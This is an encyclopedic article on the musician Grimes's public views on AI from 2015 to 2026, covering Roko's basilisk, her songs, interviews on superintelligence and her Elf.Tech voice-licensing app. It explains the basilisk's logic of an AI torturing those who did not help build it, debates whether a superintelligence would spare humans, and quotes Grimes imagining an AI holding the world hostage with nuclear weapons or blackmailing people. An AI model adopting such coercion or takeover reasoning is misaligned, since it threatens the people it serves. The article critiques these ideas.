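# Grimes on artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2026

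## Roko's basilisk and the first songs about AI, 2015 to 2020

Grimes is a Canadian musician, producer and visual artist who has worked artificial intelligence into her songs, videos and interviews since 2015. She was born Claire Boucher, and since 2018 her legal name has been c, after the symbol for the speed of light. She studied neuroscience at McGill University in Montreal, taught herself to make music on a computer, and found a wide audience with the albums *Visions* (2012) and *Art Angels* (2015). Journalists report her views on AI partly because few pop stars discuss it at such length, and partly because of her relationship with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. They went public as a couple in 2018 and later had three children. Musk was already warning about the dangers of AI, and many people thought her remarks echoed his business. Vice's *Is Grimes Really Making ‘Silicon Valley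 Propaganda’?* argued instead that her interest in AI came first and brought the two together.

### Roko's basilisk

The earliest trace of that interest is a joke about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted the thought experiment in 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roko meant it as an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal that an ideal AI would pursue human goals in a way that leaves room for moral progress. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* explains that Roko tried to use Yudkowsky's own decision theory to argue against the proposal.

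The argument starts from the assumption that somebody will eventually build an extremely powerful AI that wants to do as much good as possible. Each year of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented, so it would want people in the past to have hurried. It couldn't reach back and make them, but it could influence them if they were able to work out in advance how it would behave. People who foresaw that the AI would torture anyone who had known about it and not helped to build it might give money and labour to the project out of fear. An AI that wanted this effect would then have a reason to be the kind of AI that carries out the torture. Many of the people it would punish would be long dead, so in the version that *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) gives, the AI tortures a copy of each person instead.

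The strange idea that a future punishment could shape past behaviour relies on Newcomb's paradox, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A predictor that is almost never wrong sets out two boxes. The first holds a small sum. The second holds a fortune if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The money is already in place when you choose, so taking both seems to carry no risk, yet the people who leave rich are those who take only the second box. Some decision theories, including Yudkowsky's, recommend taking only the second box because your choice and the prediction are logically connected, even though the choice cannot cause the prediction. In Roko's version, the human is the predictor and the AI is the chooser.

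A threat can only influence someone who has heard it, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing a person who had never thought about it. On this argument, reading about the basilisk is what puts you in danger, and the name refers to the legendary creature that kills with a glance. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky's reply to Roko, written in capital letters, which said that thinking in detail about whether superintelligences (AIs that far outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) might blackmail you is the only thing that gives them a motive to follow through. The post was taken down, and Yudkowsky banned the subject from the site for several years. This probably made the idea more famous than the argument alone would have.

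The argument is weak, and *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* notes that LessWrong's users did not generally accept it. Once the AI exists, the people of 2010 have already acted, and torture cannot change what they did. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* says the AI would therefore, by default, see punishment as a waste of resources. A defender can reply that the AI might carry out its threats on principle, because being the kind of agent that does so is what made them work. Some decision procedures do lead to this behavior, but it requires a great deal of shared information and trust between the two sides, and nobody can inspect the mind of a machine that does not exist yet. If people's fear does not depend on what the AI actually does, the AI benefits from the fear either way and has no need to torture anyone.

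Roko's argument also has the flaw that sinks Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks damnation. Pascal had to assume that there was only one God worth worrying about, and Roko's argument needs the same assumption about AIs. Let *p* be the probability of a future AI that punishes people for not helping it, and *q* the probability of one that punishes those same people if they do help, perhaps because they backed its rival. If the punishment has size *H* and helping requires a sacrifice of size *C*, then helping is worthwhile only when (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *C*. Increasing *H* strengthens the case for helping only if *p* is larger than *q*, and nobody has a good way to estimate either probability.

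Finally, a person can refuse to give in. Blackmail works only on people who might give in, so an AI has no reason to threaten someone who reliably ignores threats of this kind. Yudkowsky has said that, under the decision theories he worked on, rational agents should ignore them. In remarks that the RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* quotes, he puts the chance of a friendly AI torturing people who failed to help it at about zero, and calls his removal of the post "a huge mistake". One dissenting post, *Roko’s basilisk may work on humans*, argues that the standard reassurances are inconclusive, because an argument can change what people do just because they keep thinking about it. That is a fair point about psychology, but it gives no reason to think that any AI would carry out the punishment.

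For the 2015 video of her song "Flesh Without Blood", Grimes created a Marie Antoinette character called Rococo Basilisk, a pun on Roko's basilisk and rococo, the ornate French style of the 18th century. Musk thought of the same pun in 2018, found online that Grimes had already made it, and wrote to her on Twitter. An essay in The Conversation that year left open whether she had thought through the philosophy, and the character alone is little evidence. She knew the idea by 2015 and found it funny, but by 2022 she had lost patience with it.

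### "We Appreciate Power"

Three years after the video, Grimes wrote a whole song from the perspective of people who give in to AI. "We Appreciate Power", an industrial rock single with her frequent collaborator HANA, came out in late November 2018. Its narrator is a girl group that makes propaganda for AI. Grimes took the idea from the Moranbong Band, a North Korean group. Kim Jong-un selected its members to spread a pro-regime message, according to Dazed's *Grimes is back with new single ‘We Appreciate Power’*. The group in the song tells listeners to submit and upload their minds. The Brown Daily Herald's *Grimes releases technology-themed single ‘We Appreciate Power’* (2018) quoted a verse that taunts anyone who isn't "backed up on a drive". The singers admit that people may call them insane, but they say "AI will reward us when it reigns."

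The press statement went further than the lyric. Business Insider attributed it to her record label, 4AD, and Fact's *Written from the perspective of a Pro-AI Girl Group Propaganda machine* (2018) reprinted it. The statement said that AI was coming "whether you want it or not", and that the "future General AI overlords" would notice who had listened to the song and be "less likely to delete your offspring". This is a version of Roko's basilisk in which people could reduce their risk of punishment by listening to a song instead of devoting themselves to building the AI.

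Critics disagreed about how seriously to take "We Appreciate Power." Paper magazine's *Listen to the New Grimes Song Right Now* (2018) described the song as an enthusiastic welcome for "our incoming robot overlords" and attributed it to her known fascination with AI. WBGO's *On 'We Appreciate Power,' Grimes Helps Us Greet Our AI Overlords* (2018) treated it as cyberpunk play-acting, in keeping with the science fiction influence that had always been present in her music. In 2023, TIME noted that some fans had assumed she was being flippant, but wrote that she had since "doubled down in her devotion" to the overlords.

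The evidence best supports reading the song as role-play. The label named a narrator who works for a girl group modelled on a dictator's house band, an odd choice for a sincere recommendation. TIME argues for devotion on the grounds that Grimes went on to make AI songs, lullabies, visual art and a chatbot of herself. Those works show that she enjoys the technology, but not that she expects a machine to spare her children because she was polite to it. Straight satire would require her to think the girl group is wrong, but she wanted some of what it promotes. In November 2019, when the theoretical physicist Sean Carroll raised the prospect of people merging with computers on his podcast *Mindscape*, she said, "I really want that." She also told him that, when thinking about the future, she chooses to believe "the most fun thing that I can believe at any given time". Where there was no proof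 either way, she would choose the future imagined by Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels describe a society where humans and superintelligent machines live happily together.

Her next album supports the role-play reading, but only up to a point. The title of *Miss Anthropocene*, released on 21 February 2020, combines a beauty queen, a misanthrope and the name for the age of human damage to the planet. Its central figure is a goddess of climate change who welcomes it, and the same pantheon includes gods of AI, pollution, plastic surgery and social media. Grimes described the record to Carroll as "a study in villainy" and said that she liked Voldemort and had no interest in Harry Potter. So she often sang from the villain's side. When Carroll asked about climate change, she dropped the role at once, agreeing that it was bad and saying that the album's contrary stance was meant to provoke. She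 never quite dropped the role on AI, and in the same conversation she wondered whether humans were "just an obsolete species" and AI the next stage of evolution.

In an interview with Hudson (2020), *Grimes Doesn't Care If You're Mad at Her*, Grimes said "I feel like two people" and called her online self a different identity. Vice liked the album but argued that an artist who turns herself into a demon has given herself "a bit of an out" when people object to what she says.

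### The end of human art

People did object to one thing she told Carroll when speaking for herself. "I feel like we're in also the end of art," she said. "Human art." She said that once there is artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual task), "it's just going to be so much better at making art than us." She thought machines could master science and art within ten years, by 2029, but that 20 or 30 years was more likely, which would be between 2039 and 2049.

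Grimes argued that AI would start to improve itself and do ten years of work in a day. It would learn to emulate human hormones and feelings, which would let it recognise great art, and it would eventually stop making art for people and work to its own standards. Carroll doubted the claim about feelings, because a machine without a body doesn't get hungry or bored and will sit idle until someone gives it a command. Grimes agreed that motivation was a real problem but said that self-awareness would supply it. This was a guess, and both said they weren't experts. Her better evidence was the board game Go, where a computer had beaten the best humans with moves that people called beautiful. But in Go, wins and losses measure whether a program is improving, and songs have no equivalent measure. Carroll also cited an experiment in which listeners found a computer's imitation of Chopin more Chopin-like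 than one of the composer's own early pieces, but Grimes said the comparison wasn't quite fair to Chopin.

Grimes's tone annoyed people. "We might be the last artists ever," she said, "which feels fun." She added that live music would soon be obsolete because audiences prefer a "clean, finished, fake world". In *A Tale of Two Grimes*, in the winter 2019 issue of Interview, she said more bluntly that this could be the last decade in which artists did not have to compete with computers, and the last human art that anyone would care about. The singer Zola Jesus called her "the voice of silicon fascist privilege" in tweets she later deleted. Devon Welsh, formerly of the duo Majical Cloudz and a former partner of Grimes, compared her remarks to propaganda and asked whether this was a future for everyone "or just the wealthy few". Grimes answered that she cared about the future of art and saw no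 harm in speculating about it. She also said on Twitter that she did not mean humans would stop making art, according to mxdwn's *Grimes Says Live Music Will Become Obsolete Soon* (2019).

Both musicians objected mainly that Grimes could afford to enjoy the forecast, not that it was wrong. Vice's writer supported this point with a survey in which over two-thirds of professional musicians said they were struggling to make a living wage.

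There is now some evidence to check the forecast against. The streaming service Deezer receives tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day. They account for only a small share of plays there, and many of those plays are fraudulent.

Computers now compete with human musicians, as Grimes expected, at least by volume, but listeners have mostly ignored their music. This is partly because Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and because any new song has to compete with decades of old ones. Streams also measure what people choose to hear, not how good it is. Her earliest date is still three years away, so it is too early to call her wrong about machines making better art, but the idea that nobody would care about human art looks weak so far. Grimes's position has also changed. Herrera (2026) reported in *Grimes says AI can make music* that by June 2026 she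 was insisting that humans must still tell the story. She previewed her new album live that October in the packed backyard of a Brooklyn bar, though as a DJ, according to McAdory (2026) in *Grimes’s Secret Psy Opera Pop-Up*.

### Early remarks on extinction

In March 2026 Grimes told the novelist Nnedi Okorafor, in Interview's *This Is A Bigger Deal Than Jesus* (2026), that she had spent "the last six years" telling people that AI would end in "a military disaster", while they told her to stop talking nonsense. That period began around early 2020. In an interview that year, the GRAMMY Museum's 26-minute *Grimes*, she discussed *Miss Anthropocene* with the moderator Scott Goldman. Complex quoted her as speaking there of "existential risks to humanity" and of our ability to "destroy our own species technologically". Both AI and nuclear weapons fit that description, and she names neither in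 the quoted phrases.

In December 2019, Grimes told the radio host Zane Lowe that humans had only recently become able to wipe themselves out, first with the nuclear bomb, then with climate change, "and in the future possibly AI" (Waite, 2019, *Grimes talks AI and making her forthcoming album, Miss Anthropocene*). A year later, at the Web Summit technology conference, she said that superintelligence was coming and that people ought to make the rules now, before it was too late. *Grimes says she worries AI will one day 'make musicians obsolete'* (Dawson, 2020) reports that she called the situation a "knife's edge" and asked for more utopian science fiction in the same talk.

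The claim of six years of warnings is therefore true in a mild form. By the end of 2019 she had publicly listed AI among the things that might kill everyone, and by the end of 2020 she wanted rules for it. But a month before the Lowe interview she had told Carroll that she was "not necessarily of the mind that AI will wipe us out", and that winter she told Interview, "I think the AI will be cool." A warning about a military disaster is harder to find. The closest is in the Interview conversation, where she imagined being an AI and deciding whether to hold the world hostage with nuclear bombs or blackmail everyone with their search histories, and thought blackmail would be easier.

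## The case for AI: the communism video and the Lex Fridman interview, 2021 to 2022

The girl group in "We Appreciate Power" told people to submit to AI. In a TikTok video posted on 2 June 2021, Grimes described what they might get in return, arguing that AI is the fastest path to communism. She had drawn on her face in eyeliner and appeared in front of a panel from the Japanese manga *Berserk*. The video got more than a million views and 16,000 comments, according to TheWrap's *Grimes Publicly Owned After TikTok Communism Rant*, and many of the commenters made fun of her.

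### "The fastest path to communism"

Stereogum's *Grimes Has A Proposition For The Communists* printed the whole speech. Grimes began by saying that most of the communists she knows are not big fans of AI. She then gave them an argument with four steps:

1. AI could automate all the farming, and enough other work that nobody needs a job.
2. This would produce abundance, so everyone could live comfortably without working.
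3. AI could also "weed out systematic corruption".
4. Society would then come as close as possible to genuine equality.

Grimes said that AI, "if implemented correctly", would give people everything they love about communism without the collective farm, adding that "enforced farming is really not a vibe". She did not explain what correct implementation would involve.

A lot depends on that condition, because growing enough food for everyone does not guarantee that everyone gets to eat. Suppose that a person's income is *w* + *s* × *Y*, where *w* is the person's wage, *Y* is everything the machines earn and *s* is the share of the machines that the person owns. Full automation makes *Y* enormous and pushes *w* towards zero, so someone who owns no machines ends up with little or no income, however large *Y* becomes. To reach Grimes's conclusion, people would have to own the machines in common,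 or a government would have to tax the owners and share out the money. Abundance would make sharing easier, since a small part of a huge output could keep everyone comfortable, but the owners would still have to give it up. A society in which ten people owned everything would not be genuinely equal, even if everyone in it were comfortable.

The claim about corruption is even weaker. An AI could probably check public spending for suspicious payments more thoroughly than any team of auditors. But officials would still have to act on what it found, and whoever controlled the system could tell it to ignore payments to their friends. Schroeder noted in *Grimes trends thanks to her TikTok about AI and communism* that Grimes gave no real specifics.

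Williams (2021), in *People are confused by Grimes' TikTok about technology and communism*, reported that some of Grimes's fans thought the plan could work if the community controlled the machines, but doubted that billionaires like her "lil boyfriend" would give AI away for free. Others told her that communism is about collective ownership and that "nobody has to work" was never the goal. That is mostly right, though Marx hoped machinery would give people more free time.

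Many other replies accused her of hypocrisy. Lewis (2021), in *Grimes leaves TikTok users baffled with bizarre video about AI and communism*, quoted one tweet complaining that she had gone from quoting Stalin to siding with Musk. Grimes later explained that she had put a Stalin quotation in her high school yearbook ironically, as an insult to the school. A year before the video, as Stereogum recalled, she had said that income inequality was a big problem but that she could "make an exception" for Musk. Her choice of boyfriend and especially this remark make the gap in her argument harder to overlook, though they have no bearing on whether automation leads to equality.

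The idea itself was respectable enough. Williams pointed readers to *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), in which the British journalist Aaron Bastani argues that technology could end scarcity by producing goods with very little human labour. Bastani treats this as a political project and wants services such as housing and healthcare to be free. Grimes kept the idea of automated production but left out most of the politics.

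Under the video she wrote that she was not a communist and that it was a joke, "but maybe the technocrats and communists could get along!" The joke was mainly in the delivery, because she later defended much of the argument seriously. In early 2023 she laughed about this habit with the journalist Mike Solana in *BASE REALITY*, saying that a chatbot trained on her messages kept excusing crazy remarks as performance art and admitting that she did the same thing "way too much".

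### Private ownership

Grimes's serious version of the argument came out almost eleven months after the video, when Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts long interviews, released their conversation as *Lex Fridman Podcast* #281 on 29 April 2022. She told him that people around her were always talking about dismantling capitalism, and that the idea of abolishing private ownership scared her. She saw "almost no way to do that without a police state".

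She agreed that capitalism has major flaws and proposed "social capitalism", in which companies count social good as a form of profit. A company could then keep its earnings steady, rather than trying to grow every quarter, and put that effort into something useful. Her main example of useful work overlooked under capitalism was motherhood, which is difficult, essential and unpaid. She thought society might pay mothers, but did not know where the money would come from, and reminded Fridman that she was not an economist.

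These doubts make the 2021 argument harder to complete. If the machines stay in private hands, equality depends on the owners choosing to share or a government forcing them to. Relabelling social good as profit would not bring about either, because a company cannot pay its bills with social good. Grimes answered that inefficiency is the real problem. She thought technology could fix a lot of things more easily than "fighting the powers that be" could. Her manager, for instance, was building an app to read musicians' contracts, explain them and collect royalties, so that artists would lose less of their income to middlemen.

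The app is a better example than anything in the video. Software can replace a person who takes a cut for doing paperwork, but the owner of an app that every musician depends on could easily become the new middleman.

Grimes also praised Peter Kropotkin, the Russian anarchist, for wanting to use technology to reduce people's work and for believing that household appliances would make women more equal. But Kropotkin wanted to abolish private property and the state together, a combination she thought practically impossible.

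### Homo techno

Grimes's largest claim about the present was that *Homo sapiens* is already finished. She said people who grew up with electronics are "essentially a new species", which she called homo techno. She argued that computers extend the brain and speed up the development of every other technology, and she thought an MRI scan of her brain would look very different from a scan of a medieval person's. She cited studies of inherited memory and concluded that parents should be able to pass these changes on to their children.

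This doesn't work as biology. There are no scans of medieval brains to compare with hers. Brains change with use, but a child born today and raised without electronics would not inherit enough from her mother's years on a laptop to resemble a new species. Research on inherited memory mostly concerns animals, and its relevance to people is uncertain.

Her practical conclusion does not depend on the biology. She argued that evolution had worked by survival of the fittest until now, but that humans can now choose "intelligent design", by which she meant designing themselves. When people go blind, other functions take over the visual part of their brains, so brains are flexible enough for the choice to matter. She thought society was being "very reckless" about it, flooding people with technology that alters their brains and teaching them almost nothing about the effects. She compared social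 media to a gun and said people should take a course before using it. She was not sure who should be in charge of any of this, which leaves a large gap in her proposal.

Grimes expected integration with AI to be "extremely positive" if people chose wisely. That matches what she told Carroll in 2019 about merging with computers, and in early 2023 she still told Solana that a merger of biological and silicon life was "the best call".

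### The Culture as a model

When Fridman asked what life might look like in 30 to 100 years, Grimes recommended *Surface Detail* (2010), one of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and called its future the best she had come across in science fiction. Its superintelligences are mostly giant ships that carry people around, talk to them and are, in her words, "like friends with the humans". Ships that dislike biological company live elsewhere. There is little war and about as much equality as anyone could hope for. She preferred to call this a "protopia", a future as good as people can get, because striving for a perfect utopia feels hopeless.

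The Culture is also quite close to the society in her video, since machines do the necessary work and nobody goes without. In this future, the one she likes best, people don't need money and have largely done away with private property, which she was afraid to lose. It avoids the police state because Banks wrote the machines in charge as kind, but engineers can't make real machines kind simply by deciding that they will be.

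Grimes relied on fiction because she believes that life imitates art, so "if everything is Blade Runner, then we're gonna end up with Blade Runner". *Miss Anthropocene* was dark and cynical, and having children had made her feel responsible for making more hopeful things. Critics called this privileged, but she thought people who never imagine a good future won't get one. By 2023 she was telling Solana that optimism was a "moral imperative", and that she would argue for the most enjoyable futures even though her "logic brain" wanted to look at the question from every angle.

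In these years she chose to emphasise her hopeful predictions, partly because she thought saying them aloud would help. She may have believed them, but they are a poor guide to how likely she thought the alternatives were.

### Would a superintelligence spare humans?

Grimes told Fridman that digital consciousness is "inevitable", just after reading him a passage by Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelics, about hurling yourself into the abyss and finding a feather bed. She said people had already built things that ought to be impossible and were building them faster and faster. This is a reasonable argument that machines will become more capable, but it doesn't show that a machine will ever feel anything. She acknowledged that a machine's consciousness might be strange and hard for us to understand because it would have no hormones, though in 2019 she had expected AI to emulate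 them.

She then gave several reasons why such minds would treat people well:

- **Respect for their makers.** Religions are about gods who create conscious beings, and humans are now doing the creating. Even an AI that was unfathomably cleverer than us would recognise "the profundity of what we have accomplished".
- **Curiosity.** If engineers can measure curiosity and put it into an AI, the AI will be curious about us, and so it won't be hateful or dismissive.
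- **Dogs.** People don't look at dogs and decide to kill them all for being less clever.
- **Revival.** If humans died out anyway, AI might find other habitable planets and recreate biological life there. It is what Grimes would do if she were an AI, and she and Fridman agreed that humans are fun to watch.

She is right about the dogs insofar as being less intelligent than somebody is no reason for them to kill you. But people have wiped out species by clearing forests for farmland, and rarely because they despised the animals. Dogs do well because people like them and have spent thousands of years breeding them to be likeable. Many animals of similar intelligence have fared much worse.

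The best-known version of the case against her comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Grimes later endorsed, they argue that sufficiently intelligent AIs will develop goals that conflict with ours. Their online supplement discusses at length the hope that a curious AI would keep people safe, but it responds to xAI rather than to Grimes. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company planned to keep people safe by making its AI care about truth and curiosity. Grimes had made much the same argument a year earlier.

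*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* distinguishes the feeling of curiosity from its function. Humans investigate strange things because they enjoy finding out about them. A machine could instead estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be, and investigate when that justifies the time and resources needed to get it. It could notice that apparently pointless oddities, such as a discoloured patch of ground, sometimes matter, and set aside time for those too. An AI like this might be an excellent scientist without caring about discovery for its own sake. Once it had learned what it needed from humans, it would have no further reason to keep them.

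Grimes can answer that she was talking about an AI with curiosity deliberately built in. Even if engineers manage this, which is doubtful with current methods, the AI might not keep humans around. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares test the same kind of hope on an AI that loves symmetry. Although humans are symmetrical, the AI could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical. If it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using as few resources as possible. People did roughly this to chickens, breeding them to lay faster and keeping them in miserable conditions because that was the cheapest way to get more eggs.

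The same reasoning applies to curiosity. A curious AI could build minds more interesting than ours, or learn about us from experiments and recordings. A biologist can be curious about a frog and still dissect it. For people to end up alive, healthy and free, the AI has to care about that outcome in particular. Fridman mentioned the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of building AI systems that always doubt themselves, which at least aims in the right direction. Grimes found it interesting, but soon moved on to whether society overvalues disruption.

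The hope that AI will respect us as its makers has a similar weakness. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that very few animals look after their parents. Humans do so because they evolved with long childhoods, life in groups and grandparents who could help with the children, and no AI has that history. Grimes was hoping for admiration more than love, but admiration involves even less obligation, as when people admire ancient Egypt and still display its dead in glass cases.

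Recreating humans on another planet wouldn't save the ones who had already died. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, where an AI keeps records of humanity and sells them to distant aliens, who run digital copies of people for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard this as a happy ending. Grimes's version is nicer only because she imagined an AI with her tastes.

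The objection defeats the claim that curiosity would be enough, but it doesn't establish that a superintelligence would kill everyone. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer still questions how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, and whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and may pick up some concern for people from it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a little concern could go badly wrong. An AI with drives resembling curiosity and conservation might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself, much as kind-hearted humans might edit parasites out of nature. This is speculative too, but Grimes was the one offering reassurance, and she mostly gave reasons for an AI to find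 humans interesting.

Another question is whether anyone should want to be the dog. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky the machines might keep us as pets. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that you are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere in your life as they please, even if they never use it. On that view a kind owner's pet is still unfree, and so are the citizens of the Culture. Grimes's favourite scene illustrates the problem. *Surface Detail* opens with the murder of an enslaved woman, who wakes up on a ship and gets to choose a new body because another ship had earlier put a device in her head that recorded her mind. In Grimes's telling, nobody had asked the woman, and she never knew the device was there.

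### What she feared in 2022

In 2022, Grimes thought the most likely danger was the collapse of supply chains. War or climate change could cut people off from the technology they rely on, and most of them wouldn't know how to feed themselves without it. She blamed this kind of failure for the fall of the Bronze Age civilisations and for the Middle Ages. Historians would dispute the details, but the worry is sensible. It also counts against her video, because a society that had let AI take over all the farming would be extremely exposed to such a collapse.

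Another of Grimes's fears came from *Surface Detail*, in which some societies upload the minds of dead criminals into artificial hells and torture them forever, while their opponents fight a simulated war to have the hells shut down. She liked the idea of a war without deaths, but said that simulated hells were one of the ways technology could go "very, very, very, very wrong". The hells recall Roko's basilisk, a subject she told Fridman she hated discussing.

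She also worried about laws, mostly because they were old. She complained that bureaucracy was "starting to kill us", and suggested giving every law an expiry date and updating rules on things like AI about every five years. In 2020 she had asked for rules on superintelligence before it was too late, but now she saw removing old rules as more urgent than making new ones. The two positions are compatible, since a rule written for the AI of 2020 would be badly out of date by 2025.

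Near the end of the interview, she said that AI would probably "eventually render us obsolete". She didn't think it would do so out of malice, and she expected humans to coexist with it for a long time first. She had been reading *Novacene*, by the scientist James Lovelock, and took from it the idea that human consciousness might be the universe waking up. She suggested that humans could be like blue-green algae, at the start of something amazing.

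This optimism differs from her argument about dogs and curiosity, in which she expected humans to survive. Here she thought the story could still be a good one even if they didn't, because consciousness would continue. Her argument depends on the machines being conscious, which she assumed. If they aren't, nobody would be left to experience a universe that had AI but no people.

She put the trade-off more starkly to Solana in early 2023. She said she used to talk more about existential risk, "kind of irresponsibly", but now granted there was "always a chance it goes really, really, really bad", perhaps because an AI wanted to turn all the planets into energy. Not building AI still seemed "extremely tragic" to her. She said she was in love with humans and hoped that, if AI wiped them out, it would revive them many times over on other planets. She conceded that she was insane, then said she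 would "happily die for the whole universe to wake up".

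## Elf.Tech: licensing an AI copy of her voice, from 2023

In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI copies of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It went viral, and Universal Music Group immediately tried to get it off streaming services, according to Rolling Stone India. The services removed it after the label claimed copyright violations.

On 23 April, about a week after the song came out, Grimes instead wrote on Twitter that anyone could use an AI version of her voice "without penalty". She said she would split the royalties on any successful song equally, as she would with any collaborator, and added, "I have no label and no legal bindings." NPR's *Grimes invites fans to make songs with an AI-generated version of her voice* (2023) reported that fans posted songs immediately and that she looked forward to being a "guinea pig".

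She could move quickly because the software was nearly ready. Her manager, Daouda Leonard, also runs CreateSafe, a Los Angeles studio that makes software for musicians. CreateSafe had been working on an app called Elf.Tech since February. Leonard said in Music Business Worldwide's "Generative AI is set to revolutionize the music business" that the first version, launched at a music festival in March, showed fans augmented-reality visuals during her set and sold them avatars. On 30 April Grimes announced that Elf.Tech could now turn anyone's singing into hers.

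The American composer Holly Herndon had already tried this in 2021, when she launched the voice model Holly+ as an experiment in what she called "communal voice ownership". Hot Press recalled Holly+ when Elf.Tech came out. But Grimes was much more famous, and she made her offer just as the record industry was starting to panic.

### How it works

Elf.Tech uses a voice model, which is software trained on recordings of a singer to convert another person's singing into that singer's voice. It keeps the words, tune and timing of the performance and replaces the sound of the voice. CreateSafe called the model GrimesAI-1 and trained it only on vocals and other material that Grimes owned, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TuneCore partners with Grimes to distribute AI collaborations*.

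The quality of the AI vocal still depends on who sings the original. In Water & Music's *How we made an official GrimesAI banger*, one of the song's makers says that when he recorded the vocal himself, the result sounded like "a tiny Jewish man singing as Grimes". A singer whose voice was closer to Grimes's gave much better results.

CreateSafe set out the process in its terms:

1. The user uploads an unaccompanied vocal or records one on the site.
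2. The model converts it, and the user downloads the new vocal as an audio file.
3. The user builds a song around the file. Grimes claims no ownership of the recording, or of the composition unless it is a cover of one of her own songs.
4. The user pays $9.99 a year to distribute the song through Elf.Tech, or asks for a licence to release it elsewhere.
5. Elf.Tech collects the royalties from streaming services and pays each side its share.

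In June 2023 the distributor TuneCore opened a second way to release songs that use the voice, with stricter rules. Grimes has to approve each song, and TuneCore requires songs to credit GrimesAI as a main or featured artist. It rejects entirely AI-generated works and covers of copyrighted songs. It also forbids users to register the songs with Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copies of a recording and claiming the money those copies earn.

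Streaming a song generates one royalty for the recording and another for the songwriting. Under Elf.Tech's terms, Grimes gets half of the recording royalty and none of the songwriting royalty. Suppose a song earns $1,000 in a year for the recording and $200 for the songwriting. Grimes gets $500, and the creator gets $700, or $690.01 after the $9.99 fee. If three friends made the song and released it through TuneCore, they would split their $500 of the recording royalty, and Grimes would still get her $500 even if her voice was used for only one line.

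At $4 per thousand streams for the recording, a slightly high estimate, the song would need 250,000 streams to earn that $1,000, and about 5,000 a year for the creator's half to cover the fee. The terms also cover songs sold as digital collectibles on a blockchain. The creator adds Grimes's cryptocurrency wallet to the collection so that her share goes there.

Half the royalties is a lot for a collaborator who might only approve the finished song. But Grimes is mostly selling her name, since a creator who only wanted a good voice could hire a singer.

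Grimes refused very few uses. She told people not to be "the worst", and said she might issue copyright takedowns for really toxic lyrics. She did not want to be responsible for a viral anti-abortion song, or for a Nazi anthem unless it was a joke in the spirit of *The Producers*. She then said she wasn't sure she could legally demand takedowns.

### What the law protects

Her doubt was reasonable. Copyright protects a recording and the song on it, but not a voice. In the United States, imitating a singer without copying a recording doesn't infringe the copyright in any recording. Singers sometimes have other protection. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford under California law over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her. But these rights vary by state, and Britain gives people no general right to control the use of their likeness.

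The British law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) thought the user might own a vocal made with Elf.Tech, since the user starts the process, though Grimes could argue that supplying the tool was equally necessary. It added that she could gain rights in the vocal if the terms of use assigned them to her. Under CreateSafe's terms, however, Grimes claims no ownership of the recording and leaves the copyright with its maker, although she had earlier threatened to use copyright against bad songs.

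In practice she relies on contracts. She can refuse to approve a song, and TuneCore can take down a release that breaks its rules. Neither power would help much against a stranger who used different software to make a Nazi anthem in her voice, and Lewis Silkin thought it highly unlikely that she could claim copyright in such a recording.

Most pop stars could not have offered even this much, because record companies often own their recordings and restrict how they can use them. Grimes had recently left Columbia Records (Richardson-Dupuis, 2023, *Grimes Calls First Official AI Song Cloning Her Voice a "Masterpiece"*).

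On 24 April, Grimes also said in a tweet, reprinted by Fortune (2023), that she liked the idea of "open sourcing all art and killing copyright". That would have ended Elf.Tech's business. Streaming services pay for recordings because somebody owns the copyright in them, so without copyright there would be no royalties for Grimes to take half of. By March 2026 she held a view much easier to reconcile with charging royalties, telling Interview that copyright is important but could change a great deal, for instance by paying people for fan fiction.

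In 2024, Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) made a person's voice, including simulations of it, a protected property right. A law like this gives artists such as Grimes a defined property right that they can license, but this one is only a state law.

Record companies had a separate dispute with AI companies over whether they could train their models on copyrighted songs. Warner Music and other major labels sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Herrera reports that Warner settled with both in late 2025, and the following June its chief executive shared a conference stage with Grimes.

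### What came of it

The first official release was "Cold Touch", by the Los Angeles producer Kito, in May 2023. Kito wrote it with Fred Ball and Nina Nesbitt from the perspective of an AI trying to understand love, according to Uproxx's *The First Officially Released Song Using Grimes' AI Voice Is Here*. Nesbitt sang the vocal, which the model converted into Grimes's voice. Grimes called the song a "masterpiece". Within weeks she also signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. In January 2024 the DJ 3LAU released a song that combined GrimesAI with an AI model of his own music. Sternlicht (2024) described the song as partly an advertisement for the two models.

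The figures for Elf.Tech's popularity are hard to reconcile. The New York Times reported that by 24 May 2023 users had made more than 15,000 converted vocals and submitted more than 300 finished songs to streaming services. That summer Leonard said "hundreds of songs" were going to streaming services every day, and he and Grimes hoped for 10,000 records by the end of the year. But in November, Music Business Worldwide's *CreateSafe, the company behind Grimes AI, raises $4.6m in seed round* put the total since launch at just over 1,000 songs.

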